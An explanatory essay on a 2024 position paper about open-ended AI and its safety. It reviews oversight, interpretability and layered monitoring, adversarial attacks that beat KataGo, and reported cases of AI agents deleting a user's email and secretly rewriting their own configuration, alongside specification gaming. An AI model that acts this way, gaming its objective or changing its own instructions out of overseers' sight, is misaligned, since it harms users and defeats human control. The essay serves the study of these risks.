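# The safety of open-ended AI in the 2024 position paper by Feryal Behbahani and colleagues

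## The paper and what it means by open-endedness

A process is open-ended if it keeps producing new things indefinitely. Biological evolution is the usual example, and human science and technology are another. Researchers in artificial life, a field that builds lifelike processes in software, have tried since the 1990s to make open-ended ones. They still disagree about how to measure open-endedness, and some doubt that it can be measured.

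In June 2024, eight researchers at Google DeepMind published *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper with no new experiments. They argued that any artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI), meaning AI that does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, must be open-ended. They proposed a formal definition of open-endedness and sketched how to build open-ended systems from foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, such as the language models behind chatbots. In a section on risks, they argued that a system people cannot understand or steer is not worth building. They presented the paper in a talk on 25 July 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences.

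The paper has eight authors. Edward Hughes and Michael Dennis are equal first authors, and Feryal Behbahani is fourth. The paper's views on safety are hers as a co-author, but no passage can be attributed to her alone because the authors do not say who wrote which part.

Behbahani also worked on two related projects, AdA and Genie. AdA (Adaptive Agent) is a program that acts in a simulated 3D world and works out the hidden rules of unfamiliar tasks by trial and error, in about the time a practised human player needs. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) credits her with research vision, team leadership, agent research and writing, and names her and Hughes as the people to contact. She had a smaller part in Genie, a model trained on videos of platform games that turns a single picture into a world a person can play in. *Genie* (Bruce,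 Dennis and colleagues, 2024) lists her contribution as "strategic advice". Seven of the position paper's eight authors also worked on Genie. dblp's *Feryal M. P. Behbahani*, a publication list that runs to February 2025, has one new paper after the position paper, on training language models to correct their own mistakes. No later safety statement of her own has been found.

Hughes and colleagues base their main claim on the argument that people and societies gain knowledge through open-ended invention, by guessing, testing the guesses against evidence, and building on what survives. An intelligence that outdoes people across a wide range of tasks has to do this as well. They add a practical reason, which is that good text from the internet may soon run out, and people seldom keep full records of how an idea or an invention came about. Hughes and colleagues accept that a dataset sufficient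 for ASI could exist in principle, but they doubt that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance, so the system would have to gather much of it by trying things.

The argument depends mostly on the step from "superhuman at many tasks" to "endlessly inventive", which works only if discovery is one of the tasks. A fixed machine that beat every human at every item on a long list could count as superhuman and never produce anything new again. Behbahani and colleagues make a similar point when they note that an algorithm built to pass the Turing test need not produce any novelty once it has passed. The claim that an ASI must be endlessly inventive is fairly strong for one that does science, and weaker for one that only performs existing jobs very well.

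### The definition

The definition has two conditions, novelty and learnability. A system counts as open-ended for a given observer when its series of artifacts meets both, and not otherwise. An artifact is anything the system produces, such as a proof, an aircraft design or the latest version of an agent in training. After seeing artifacts 1 to *t*, the observer uses them to predict a later artifact *T*. The loss, written ℓ(*t*, *T*), measures how wrong that prediction is, and E[ ] is the average over any randomness in the system.

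Novelty is the condition

$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

If the observer stops learning at any moment, every future artifact will be followed at some point by one that the observer would predict less well. There can be stretches without a harder artifact, as long as one eventually appears. The observer's loss could keep rising towards a ceiling forever, rather than growing without limit, and still satisfy the formula.

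Learnability holds the artifact fixed and lets the observer's experience grow:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t < t' < T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Seeing more of the past must always make the observer better at predicting what comes later. Lisa Soros, an open-endedness researcher quoted in the paper, says more informally that the observer will be surprised, but "in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

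An invented example with four artifacts shows how the two conditions fit together. The numbers are average losses.

| Artifacts seen | Loss on artifact 2 | Loss on artifact 3 | Loss on artifact 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 2 | – | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 3 | – | – | 1.3 |

The rows of the table illustrate novelty. If an observer stopped learning after one artifact, its loss would rise over the next three (1.0, 1.4, 1.9), and if it stopped after two, it would still find artifact 4 harder than artifact 3 (1.6 against 1.1). Learnability appears in the columns, where the loss on artifact 3 drops from 1.4 to 1.1 with experience and the loss on artifact 4 drops from 1.9 to 1.6 to 1.3. Four artifacts cannot prove novelty, because the formula requires that there always be a harder artifact later in the sequence. They can only show that neither condition has failed so far.

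Now change the 1.3 to 1.7. The rows still rise, so novelty is untouched, but seeing artifact 3 has made the observer worse at predicting artifact 4 (1.7 instead of 1.6), and learnability fails. It fails even though 1.7 is still better than the 1.9 the observer started with. Hughes and colleagues call their condition "rather strict" for this reason and offer a softer one, in which extra experience may fail to help as long as the probability of that stays below some small number δ:

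$$\mathbb{P}\big(\ell(t',T) \ge \ell(t,T)\big) < \delta.$$

Neither condition constrains the diagonal of the table, which holds the loss on the next artifact for an observer who has seen every artifact so far. In the original table it goes 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, so even this observer's predictions slowly get worse. Two made-up formulas show how differently the diagonal can behave under the definition. If the loss were always *T* − *t*, both conditions would hold for ever and the loss on the next artifact would stay at 1. If it were 2*T* − *t*, both would still hold, but the loss on the next artifact would be *T* + 1 and would grow without end. Both systems are open-ended, but the difference between them is large for anyone who has to supervise one.

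### Two televisions that fail

Behbahani and colleagues test the definition on two kinds of noisy television. One shows uniform random static, which is learnable because a viewer can model its statistics better and better. Once the viewer has learned them, the details of each frame are still unpredictable, but this randomness averages out, and later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. The paper says the static stops being novel when the viewer's model has converged. Read literally, though, the formula gives no novelty even at the start if all frames come from the same distribution and the viewer makes the same forecast for each, because the expected loss is then the same for every future frame.

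In the other television example, someone keeps changing the channel, and each new channel has an arbitrary new distribution. A change of channel may well be novel, but the old channels carry no information about the next one, so a longer history does not in general lower the loss, and learnability fails. Together, the two examples show that the definition excludes trivial ways of being endlessly surprising.

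### Who is watching

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. The paper gives the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find every design novel but can't learn anything from them. A student of aerospace engineering finds the designs new and can learn the principles behind them, so the system is open-ended for the student. A superintelligent alien with vast knowledge of aircraft understands the designs but finds nothing new in them.

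AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, produced a series of strategies as it trained. Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended for expert players because its moves looked improbable to professionals, people improved by studying them, and the program kept finding strategies that beat people who had studied the earlier ones. An oracle that already knew perfect play would find nothing new in such a program. An average club player would eventually be unable to follow its play and would stop learning from it.

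The observer also decides what is interesting by choosing the loss. For example, a research student reading another laboratory's papers cares about the method and not the font, so only errors about the method count. But the observer must fix the loss beforehand, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, an observer could discard the system's output, invent a more interesting sequence, and call the system open-ended because of that sequence.

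Critics have said that a definition tied to an observer cannot support objective claims. Behbahani and colleagues answer that the claim becomes measurable once the observer is fixed, and that for human observers one could test how well people predict the system. This seems right as far as it goes, but it means that "open-ended" is an incomplete description unless an observer is named, and that a system could be open-ended for other machines but not for any human. Behbahani and colleagues acknowledge that an ASI with a better memory than ours might still find its own output learnable after people no longer could, and they put human observers first for safety purposes.

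### For how long

Real observers watch for a limited time, so Behbahani and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended, with time horizon τ, if the conditions hold for times before τ, and infinitely open-ended if they hold however large τ is. The limit can come from the observer. For example, someone reading ever harder Wikipedia articles in a sensible order would keep finding novelty and learning until their memory filled up. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule, however many articles they have already read.

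AdA's limit comes from the system. The artifacts are successive versions of the agent, and the observer tries to predict what each will be able to do. During training, an automatic curriculum picks tasks at the edge of the agent's current ability, so new skills keep appearing in an order a person can follow. According to Hughes and colleagues, the novelty starts to level off after about a month of training because the tasks are not rich enough and the agent's neural network is not large enough. They conclude that AdA is open-ended with a horizon of about one month, and would almost certainly no longer be open-ended with ten times the computing power.

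The month is best read as a rough estimate. Bauer and colleagues measured the agent's scores on tasks it had not trained on, and they mention that gains had slowed for every size of model they compared. Their curves don't show how well a person could predict the agent, which is the quantity in the definition. The position paper also gives the size of the task space as 25 billion task variants, but in the AdA experiments that was the size of the training pool (50,000 worlds times 500,000 games), out of a space of more than 10<sup>40</sup> possible tasks. The ceiling therefore has less to do with the number of tasks than with how much they differ in kind. The experiments do support the position paper's diagnosis, since a pool of 25 billion tasks gave better scores than one of 200 million, and larger networks did better than small ones. Behbahani and colleagues want richer worlds to extend the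 horizon, and they name learned simulators such as Genie as one possible source. The 2024 version of Genie was some way from that. Bruce and colleagues report that it remembered 16 frames and ran at about one frame per second.

### Models trained on fixed data

AlphaGo and AdA are open-ended but narrow. Foundation models are general, but Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that they were not open-ended, for the same reason that television static is not. Developers typically train such a model on a fixed dataset. Since the model learned the distribution of that data, the distribution must be learnable. An observer who can also learn it will eventually know everything that can be known about it, and from then on only chance variation in the model's output will be unpredictable to them.

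The conclusion applies to "any observer who can model their training dataset", but no human can model a large part of the internet. Behbahani and colleagues concede that a foundation model may look open-ended to people across a broad enough field, because human memory is limited. For human observers, the case rests instead on how often models of the time failed to produce solutions that were both new and correct in narrower work such as planning.

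They make two further concessions. Developers periodically retrain their models on new data, including the models' own conversations with people, so the dataset is not really fixed. A model's answer also depends on the text it has been given, which, they write, "breaks the logic that they cannot be open-ended", since someone could keep feeding ideas back to the model to recombine while an outside check picked out the valid results. Their remaining claim, made in mid-2024, is about models trained once on passive data. It does not apply to a model coupled to a search procedure and a way to test what it finds, which is the kind of system they wanted built.

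## The authors' case that open-ended AI must stay understandable and steerable

In the fourth section of the position paper, Hughes and colleagues argue that open-ended systems bring risks beyond those of existing foundation models. They want researchers to work on safety and open-endedness together, because the right safeguard may depend on the system's design. They describe people and AI as both creating and sharing knowledge. AI builds on knowledge created by AI and learns from people, while people learn from what AI creates and build on each other's work. Further knowledge emerges from all these exchanges together. Each of these processes can go wrong, and each is also a place to add a safeguard.

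The scheme loosely follows Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). ARCHES sorts 29 research directions by what people need to do with an AI system (comprehend, instruct or control it) and by whether one or many people delegate to one or many systems.

### What AI creates and does

A system that keeps inventing may invent things that people can misuse. Hughes and colleagues cite the case of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals that designs molecules. MegaSyn normally rewards a candidate for acting on a disease target and penalises it for predicted toxicity. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats, the company's researchers changed the program to reward toxicity as well, and steered it towards compounds like the nerve agent VX.

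*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reproduces the 2022 commentary in which Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, reported the result with Fabio Urbina and two other co-authors. In less than six hours, MegaSyn generated 40,000 molecules that met their scoring threshold. These included VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules that the toxicity model rated as more toxic than publicly known agents.

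These ratings are only predictions. The team tested none of the substances, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The magazine quoted Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar, who said that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown how far theory can be from practice. In *A different shade of grey*, a reply to the commentary, von Csefalvay (2022) argued that computational chemists already knew they could run such models in reverse. He added that no model reliably predicts whether a given molecule can be made at a reasonable cost, and that virtually all of the 40,000 were probably useless in practice.

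The MegaSyn case also fits the argument less well than it first appears. Hughes and colleagues cite it to show what may happen when AI creates things "without direction", but MegaSyn's operators chose a bad target and steered the program to it. If a system is easy to steer, it matters a great deal who steers it, and Hughes and colleagues hardly discuss that.

Behbahani and colleagues think the danger grows when a system acts on its inventions immediately. The open-ended systems of 2024 acted in narrow simulations, but later ones might keep learning while deployed in the real world. Two known faults of AI agents would then matter more. In goal misgeneralization, an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it in other situations. For example, a robot trained to fetch a red box might learn to fetch anything red. In specification gaming, an agent follows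 its instructions literally but defeats their purpose. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt might cover its camera.

Hughes and colleagues look for remedies in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. They regard open-ended search as a very aggressive form of this, so methods that make reinforcement learning safer might carry over to open-ended systems. Safe exploration keeps the agent away from disastrous actions while it learns, and impact regularization penalises it for large side effects. Both methods deal with what an agent does to its surroundings, so neither would have helped with MegaSyn, which only produced a list. When an invention does harm only after a person uses it, someone has to check the invention itself.

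### Understanding and guiding it

Hughes and colleagues write that human observers can give informed oversight only if they "at least partially understand the significance" of the new artifacts an open-ended AI produces, and that understanding them gets harder as they become more complex. They see two approaches to this problem.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model. Doing this by hand would take a formidable effort in every field an open-ended system entered. Automated interpretability, in which AI models write the explanations, might keep pace as the system grows more complex. Hughes and colleagues admit that this would be difficult, since the explaining models would have to be able to explain anything. People would also need a reason to trust those models.

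The second approach is to design the system to explain itself, or even to have teaching as its purpose. Behbahani and colleagues point to research on getting a model to report what it implicitly knows, and to debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge.

People who understand a system must still be able to direct it. A designer can redirect an ordinary reinforcement learning agent by changing its objective, but open-ended systems often have no well-defined objective to change and are "increasingly unpredictable by design". One option is to let people choose which artifacts the system develops further, as in Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by selecting the ones they liked. Hughes and colleagues call this "open-endedness from human feedback". They add that a full solution "must actively raise unexpected and possibly important artifacts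 to the user's attention". This is demanding because the system, or something attached to it, would have to predict what users would want to know about before they thought to ask.

Hughes and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to direct an open-ended system effectively towards any objective while keeping it open-ended. If people could direct such systems as easily as single agents, existing work on objectives that keep an agent under human control might apply. The difficulty of directing them also affects their usefulness, because in a field as wide as all of mathematics or all proteins, an undirected system could spend its time on obscure theorems or useless proteins.

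### Society and the system as a whole

New artifacts affect markets, organisations and states as well as individual users. Hughes and colleagues warn of feedback loops like those in a flash crash, when prices collapse within minutes as automated traders react to one another. They also cite David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, known for the dilemma that a technology is easy to change before anyone knows what harm it will do, but hard to change once the harm is clear, because people by then depend on it. Hughes and colleagues want decision-makers to adapt rules quickly, after the fact where necessary, so that they can gather information without letting bad artifacts become entrenched.

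Open-endedness should make the dilemma worse. Under the novelty condition, however much regulators have learned by a given date, some later artifact will be harder for them to predict, so rules written for the artifacts they know about will always be partly out of date.

A system made of safe parts may still be unsafe. Hughes and colleagues give the example of two systems that are each open-ended alone but stop being open-ended when they interact. This would end progress and the ability to respond to new challenges. If such problems are inevitable and unpredictable, they argue, safety should be "anti-fragile", meaning that it should adapt to failures and get stronger from them. In practice, that means monitoring, understanding new risks, and coordinating a quick response.

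The idea owes much to the physicist David Deutsch, whose book *The Beginning of Infinity* they cite. In a TEDGlobal talk, Deutsch (2005) proposed carving "problems are inevitable" and "problems are soluble" in stone. Some problems cannot be foreseen because they depend on knowledge that nobody has yet, and no precaution can prevent them, so he wanted people to get better at fixing problems as well as avoiding them. The Times Higher Education review of the book describes his related distinction between prediction, which reasons from present knowledge, and prophecy, which fails to imagine future knowledge.

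A solvable problem may still go unsolved. Deutsch said in the same talk that survival depends on "whether we create the relevant knowledge in time". Anti-fragile safety therefore works only for failures after which people can still learn and act.

Jin and Lee (2025), in *AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, develop the idea further. They distinguish a robust system, which withstands expected shocks, and a resilient one, which recovers from shocks, from an antifragile one, which improves because of them. They also give a formula for what a blind spot costs. Suppose a developer has a mistaken picture of the world and picks the plan that looks best in it. Let Δ be how much worse that plan does in reality than the truly best plan. If the mistaken picture misjudges the chosen plan by at least *c* and the truly best plan by at most ε, and the chosen plan looks better than the best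 one by at most δ, then

$$\Delta \ge c - (\delta + \varepsilon).$$

With made-up values of 10 for *c*, 3 for δ and 2 for ε, the developer loses at least 5. More data of the familiar kind will not reduce the loss as long as the picture rules out the neglected disaster. Jin and Lee therefore want developers to expose systems to rare events on purpose. They propose doing this in simulations or small trials, where a failure is recoverable, and keeping ordinary safeguards in place.

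They also conclude that catastrophic failures are inevitable in complex systems, but their theorem shows only that in any world with at least three states and two steps, it is possible to construct a mistaken picture that leads to disaster. It does not show that every developer has such a picture.

### The central argument

Hughes and colleagues do not set out their main argument as a proof, but its steps are roughly these:

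1. People can direct an open-ended system safely only if they understand, at least in part, the significance of what it makes.
2. As the artifacts become more complex, people may reach a point where they can no longer learn from them.
3. Beyond that point nobody can give informed oversight, so the system may be unsafe.
4. Beyond that point the system is also no longer learnable for people. By definition it has stopped being open-ended for them, and it is much less useful to them.
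5. Keeping people able to learn from the system is therefore necessary for both safety and usefulness.

This is why they call the problems in the section "minimum specifications" for any open-ended system worth building. If they are right, safety work doesn't hold back progress, and even a researcher who cares only about discoveries would have a reason to work on interpretability.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that oversight and learnability fail together. Learnability requires only that more experience improves the observer's predictions, however bad they still are. If the loss were 2*T* − *t*, as in one of the made-up formulas in the previous section, an overseer would keep learning but fall further behind, so oversight could become hopeless while the system still counted as open-ended. Conversely, under the strict definition, a single misleading artifact breaks learnability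 but need not ruin oversight. These are inferences from the formulas, and Hughes and colleagues do not discuss them.

An observer could also predict a system without understanding it. Someone might learn to forecast the next version's test score to within a percentage point without knowing how it gets that score or what else it can now do. Deutsch set a higher standard for knowledge in the 2005 talk, where he described it as an explanatory model with the same causal structure as the thing it explains. An observer could bring learnability closer to what oversight needs by choosing a loss that counts errors about causes and consequences, but that loss would be much harder to measure than a test score.

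A different problem with step 4 is that a system does not stop running when it loses the label "open-ended". Hughes and colleagues allow for this. Besides their point about an ASI with a better memory than ours, they write in an appendix that a system can be its own observer, and they give AlphaGo as an example because it trained against itself. Such a system could go on improving by its own standards after no human could follow it. Nothing in the definition would make it stop, so the people running it would have to decide whether to stop it.

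Those people might have good reasons to continue, because an artifact can be useful to people who don't understand it. A computer can check a proof that no mathematician can follow, and a clinical trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows why. How far this separates safety from usefulness depends on how much the check covers. A proof checker tests almost everything that matters about a proof, so failing to understand the proof does little harm. A trial can show that a drug helps the people who took it and still miss a rare side effect, and running a new program on its intended task reveals little about what else it does. In such cases a developer could profit from artifacts that nobody can properly oversee, and the shared interest in step 5 would disappear when oversight was most needed.

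Understanding is not enough for safety either. The chemists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals knew what their program was doing and why, and that knowledge let them use it to design poisons. Hughes and colleagues ask for understanding only as a minimum, so this example does not refute them, but it means that a system could meet their specification for understanding and still be very dangerous.

### The hole in superhuman Go programs

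Hughes and colleagues also concede in the appendix that "novelty and learnability give no guarantee of coverage". A system can keep producing new and instructive things without ever exploring some part of its field. Their evidence comes from Go, and one of them, Michael Dennis, helped produce it.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then publicly available. KataGo learned by playing against itself, much as AlphaGo did. The researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Their program gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the researchers'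 program still won 72% of 50 games.

The attacker plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

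Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo to practise and analyse games since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before. This is the most important detail for the argument about oversight, because it shows that people can spend years learning from a system's good moves without learning how it fails. The result is also somewhat reassuring, since people could understand and use the flaw once a search program had found it. This suggests that human overseers should have tools that search for failures, rather than relying on watching normal behaviour.

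The next experiments in Go tested anti-fragile safety on a small scale. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and the defender then trained against it. By the end, the defender lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had trained on. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then beat it in 81% of games at a moderate search setting. The last attacker in the series still won 42% of games when the defender searched far more deeply.

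These attackers used variations on the ring trick. People find the variations about equally easy to defend against, but the defender did not generalise from one to the next. Attackers now needed more computing power to beat it when it searched deeply, but it had mostly learned to resist the attacks it had already seen. That falls well short of what Hughes and colleagues hope for, although they also propose that people study each failure and change the system, and Tseng and colleagues think a robust Go program may be possible with significant design changes. It is also easier to learn from failure in Go, since a lost game does no harm and the next round can start at once.

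### Surprising discoveries, predictable hazards

The definition does leave room for a better outcome. Because the loss counts only the features an observer has chosen, the same system can be surprising in one respect and dull in another. An observer could keep two losses, one for discoveries and one, ℓ<sub>H</sub>, for hazards. The system would be novel and learnable under the first. Under the second, the observer would want to predict the next artifact well every time:

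$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_H(T-1,T)] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } T.$$

The definition of open-endedness that Hughes and colleagues use permits a system whose artifacts are surprising but whose hazards are predictable, though they do not propose one. An observer who had seen all of the system's earlier artifacts could forecast the hazards of the next one to within a small average error ε, however surprising it was in other ways. A program that can only send proofs to a proof checker comes fairly close, because its theorems may amaze mathematicians while the ways it could do damage stay few and familiar.

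Outside such confined settings, the condition would be hard to meet. The observer has to fix the loss in advance, so ℓ<sub>H</sub> covers only hazards that someone has already thought of. An average loss can hide a rare disaster, as years of normal play hid KataGo's weakness, so the observer would also need to limit the chance of missing any serious harm. In some fields, the hazard cannot be separated from the discovery. The structure that makes a molecule new also determines whether it is poisonous, so a chemist who is surprised by the structure may well be surprised by the toxicity. The forecast would also have to come before the system acted, so someone would have to hold back any artifact whose hazards they could not yet predict, however promising it looked.

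## How other researchers weigh creativity against control

Holding back a risky artifact may prevent later discoveries that depend on it. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask whether researchers can constrain an open-ended search to safe products without losing its creativity. Hughes and colleagues cite this paper at the start of their section on risks.

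### What a search needs along the way

Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, researchers study whatever interests them and share every finding. In the other, a central agency decides what researchers study and what they may tell each other. Central control seems likely to slow progress greatly, while the free society may publish better ways to make biological or nuclear weapons. Ecoffet and colleagues offer the comparison only as a metaphor and don't claim to know which arrangement gives the best balance.

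Control slows progress because it is hard to tell in advance which ideas will matter. For many years, AI researchers did not know how much deep neural networks could do. Open-endedness researchers use the term "stepping stones" for results that turn out to lead to further discoveries. Hughes and colleagues give the example of POET, a program that trains a population of simulated agents, each on its own obstacle course, while also changing the courses. POET regularly moves agents between courses, and some eventually solve courses that direct training could not. A designer who kept only the agents that did well on the hardest course would probably have discarded some whose skills were needed later.

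A safety filter can do the same damage. Suppose the only route to a new vaccine is an experiment that also shows how to make a virus more infectious. Banning the experiment prevents the harm but also loses the vaccine, and nobody finds out that the vaccine was possible. How often this happens is an empirical question, and Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark for it. A researcher would give a search program a list of the kinds of solution it should find and a list of the kinds it must never find, then measure how well it did on both. In a simpler version, a program would discover as many ways of moving as it could without ever trying one that hit a wall.

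Open-ended search is also hard to control because designers influence it indirectly. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what the experimenter wants, what the program rewards, and what the resulting agents come to pursue. In ordinary machine learning, the reward usually translates the goal directly, but in open-ended search it is closer to a guess about which pressures will eventually produce something good. The agents' goals can also differ from what was rewarded. For example, biological evolution rewards survival and reproduction, but it produced people who want food and sex and who use birth control to avoid having children.

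Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that it may be desirable for agents to outgrow the incentives that shaped them, since people would have little room for love, justice or creativity if they had ruthlessly maximised reproduction. But people see this as a success because they are the agents that escaped evolution's incentives. A developer is in evolution's position, and has little reason to expect that agents which drop their original incentives will adopt goals the developer likes. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that a very capable system could pursue a worthless goal, but add that agents might reach moral views like ours if there are objective moral truths. Philosophers dispute whether there are.

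Their evidence from nature is mixed. Breeders made foxes tame in 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia did great ecological harm without solving the problem they were brought in to solve. One difference is that the breeders chose the parents of every generation, whereas nobody could direct the toads after their release. This suggests that steering works better when people keep selecting, although two cases can't establish it.

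Ecoffet and colleagues leave most of their questions open and make few confident recommendations. They want researchers to stop a search partway, continue it several times with different random numbers, and see how far the results diverge. They ask whether a program could learn which incentives lead to a chosen outcome, whether agents trained in a crude simulator behave well in a more accurate one, and whether anyone could automatically explain a new kind of neural network produced by a search.

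Hughes and colleagues offer a partial answer to the problem of steering, which is to use a foundation model as a "proxy observer" inside the system. Foundation models have learned some of what people find interesting, so one could guide the search towards artifacts that people would find new and learnable. This might preserve more stepping stones than a fixed goal would. However, it selects for interest, not safety. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that what a model rates as interesting may not match human values. The system could then produce artifacts that are novel but uninformative or misleading.

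### Safety tests that go out of date

Sheth and colleagues first released their position paper in 2025 as *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*. They adopt the 2024 definition of open-endedness and work out what it implies for safety. Developers can test a fixed model before they release it, but an open-ended system keeps changing, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

They write *R<sub>t</sub>*(*A*) for the harm that an observer with the knowledge available at time *t* expects from an artifact *A*, and call the artifact acceptably safe if this is at most ε. Safety certification fails when

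$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'})\le\varepsilon \ \text{ and }\ R_t(A_{t^*})>\varepsilon.$$

If ε is 1, for example, an artifact with an estimated risk of 0.4 passes, but a later one with an estimated risk of 1.5 does not. They use the same form for alignment, but replace harm with a score for how far an artifact departs from human values. They note that the alignment failure does not follow from novelty and learnability alone.

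The formula leaves out the most worrying case, in which the observer misjudges the later artifact's risk. Both estimates use what the observer knows at time *t*, so the formula describes an observer who can already tell that the artifact will be too risky. An observer might instead estimate the risk at 0.4 and be badly wrong, as KataGo's users were about its weakness. Testing again helps only if the new test can find failures that the old one missed.

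Sheth and colleagues also cite reports about OpenClaw, a widely used AI agent. In one case, an OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's email after it compressed its working memory and lost an instruction to ask first. The user could not stop it remotely. In another, an agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. The email case shows how an agent can lose a constraint during a long task, but that has little to do with open-endedness. The second case is better evidence because the agent changed the file that was meant to guide it.

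The cause of a failure may be hard to find. An investigator would normally run the system again with one thing changed and compare the results. Sheth and colleagues argue that in an open-ended system a small change can have cascading effects, so the two runs soon differ in many ways. Saved copies of the software would help, but they can't restore the environment in which a deployed system acted. The repeated runs that Ecoffet and colleagues proposed would show how serious this problem is for a particular system.

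### A faulty step from loss to probability

Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable. Novelty means that if an observer stops learning, some later artifact will always have a higher expected loss. They infer that some later artifact will always have a lower expected probability under the observer's model.

That step is valid for a single prediction with a common measure of loss, ℓ = −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability the observer gave to what actually happened. A lower *P* always means a higher loss. But the novelty condition compares averages, and the inference does not hold for averages in general:

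| Artifact | Probability the observer gave it | Expected loss | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | always 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Later | 0.99 with chance 0.6, 0.01 with chance 0.4 | 1.85 | 0.598 |

The later artifact has a much higher expected loss, as novelty requires, but also a higher mean probability. The logarithm makes the loss from a confident mistake very large, so a few bad misses can outweigh many good predictions. If the 0.01 in the table shrank toward zero, the expected loss would grow without limit while the mean probability stayed above 0.59.

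The mistake does not affect their broader point, because the definition includes growing unpredictability in the sense of loss, but it matters for how people measure the risk. An overseer who tracked the average probability could think that forecasts were improving while the rare misses, which may be the dangerous ones, got worse.

Novelty concerns an observer who has stopped learning. It is therefore a good reason not to rely on an initial assessment, but it doesn't show that continuous supervision must fail.

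### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues describe an "impossible triangle" of speed (how quickly a system produces artifacts), novelty (how original the artifacts are) and safety (how well the system keeps to its constraints and avoids harm). They write that improving any two necessarily worsens the third, and that this trade-off is structural.

They argue for the triangle but do not measure it. Their example is OpenClaw's registry of add-on skills, which grew to more than 5,400 skills within 60 days of the agent's launch. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. These figures are consistent with rapid growth outpacing safety work, but they do not show that slower growth would have produced safer skills or that better checks would have made the skills less original.

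The claim is plausible for a system that already makes the best possible use of its safeguards, but most systems probably don't. If a laboratory produces 100 designs a day but has time to check only 20, a faster and equally accurate tool that let it check all 100 would improve safety without reducing speed or novelty. In the 2024 paper, Hughes and colleagues argue that helping people understand a system makes it both safer and more useful, which also counts partly against the claim. The triangle is best read as a warning that developers may trade safety for speed without saying so. Sheth and colleagues want them to make that choice openly, with more freedom for art and games than for drug discovery.

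Sheth and colleagues propose several remedies as research directions, not finished solutions. One is layered oversight, in which cheap monitors screen every artifact and pass suspicious ones to more capable and expensive reviewers, including people. If the monitors catch 95% of harmful artifacts and the reviewers catch 98% of those, together they catch about 93%, and even perfect reviewers could not raise that above 95%. Sheth and colleagues also suggest that the overseers keep learning as the system changes, but people would then have a second changing system to check.

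Another remedy is to limit exploration to behaviour close to what is known to be safe. If developers expand the safe region to include each new behaviour that testing shows to be safe, the search can still go far in small steps. But it may miss stepping stones that are separated from the safe region by dangerous behaviour. Small changes can also carry large risks, as when a slight alteration makes a molecule poisonous.

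A complexity budget limits how much successive artifacts may differ, so that people have time to understand each one. Sheth and colleagues give no formula for it, but one version would cap the loss on the next artifact for an observer who has seen all the earlier ones:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(T-1,T)]\le B \quad \text{for every } T.$$

A system can remain open-ended under such a budget. Of the two made-up systems described earlier, the one whose loss is *T* − *t* could go on forever with *B* = 1, while the one whose loss is 2*T* − *t* would eventually exceed any budget. Of these remedies, a budget best fits the 2024 paper's demand for understanding, because it sets the system's pace by what people can absorb.

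Sheth and colleagues want evaluation to continue for as long as the system runs, with benchmarks that change as its abilities change. Testers would try to provoke failures in both the underlying model and the whole process, including the system's environment and the path its exploration takes.

### Too early, or too late?

Sheth and colleagues write that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely deployed, so this work may seem premature to some people. But they argue that agents with lasting memory and some freedom to change themselves already show milder versions of the same problems. Ecoffet and colleagues made a similar case in 2020 for studying control in systems where little is at stake. The case for early work is strong for measurements on small systems, but weaker for detailed rules, because the right safeguards may depend on designs that do not exist yet.

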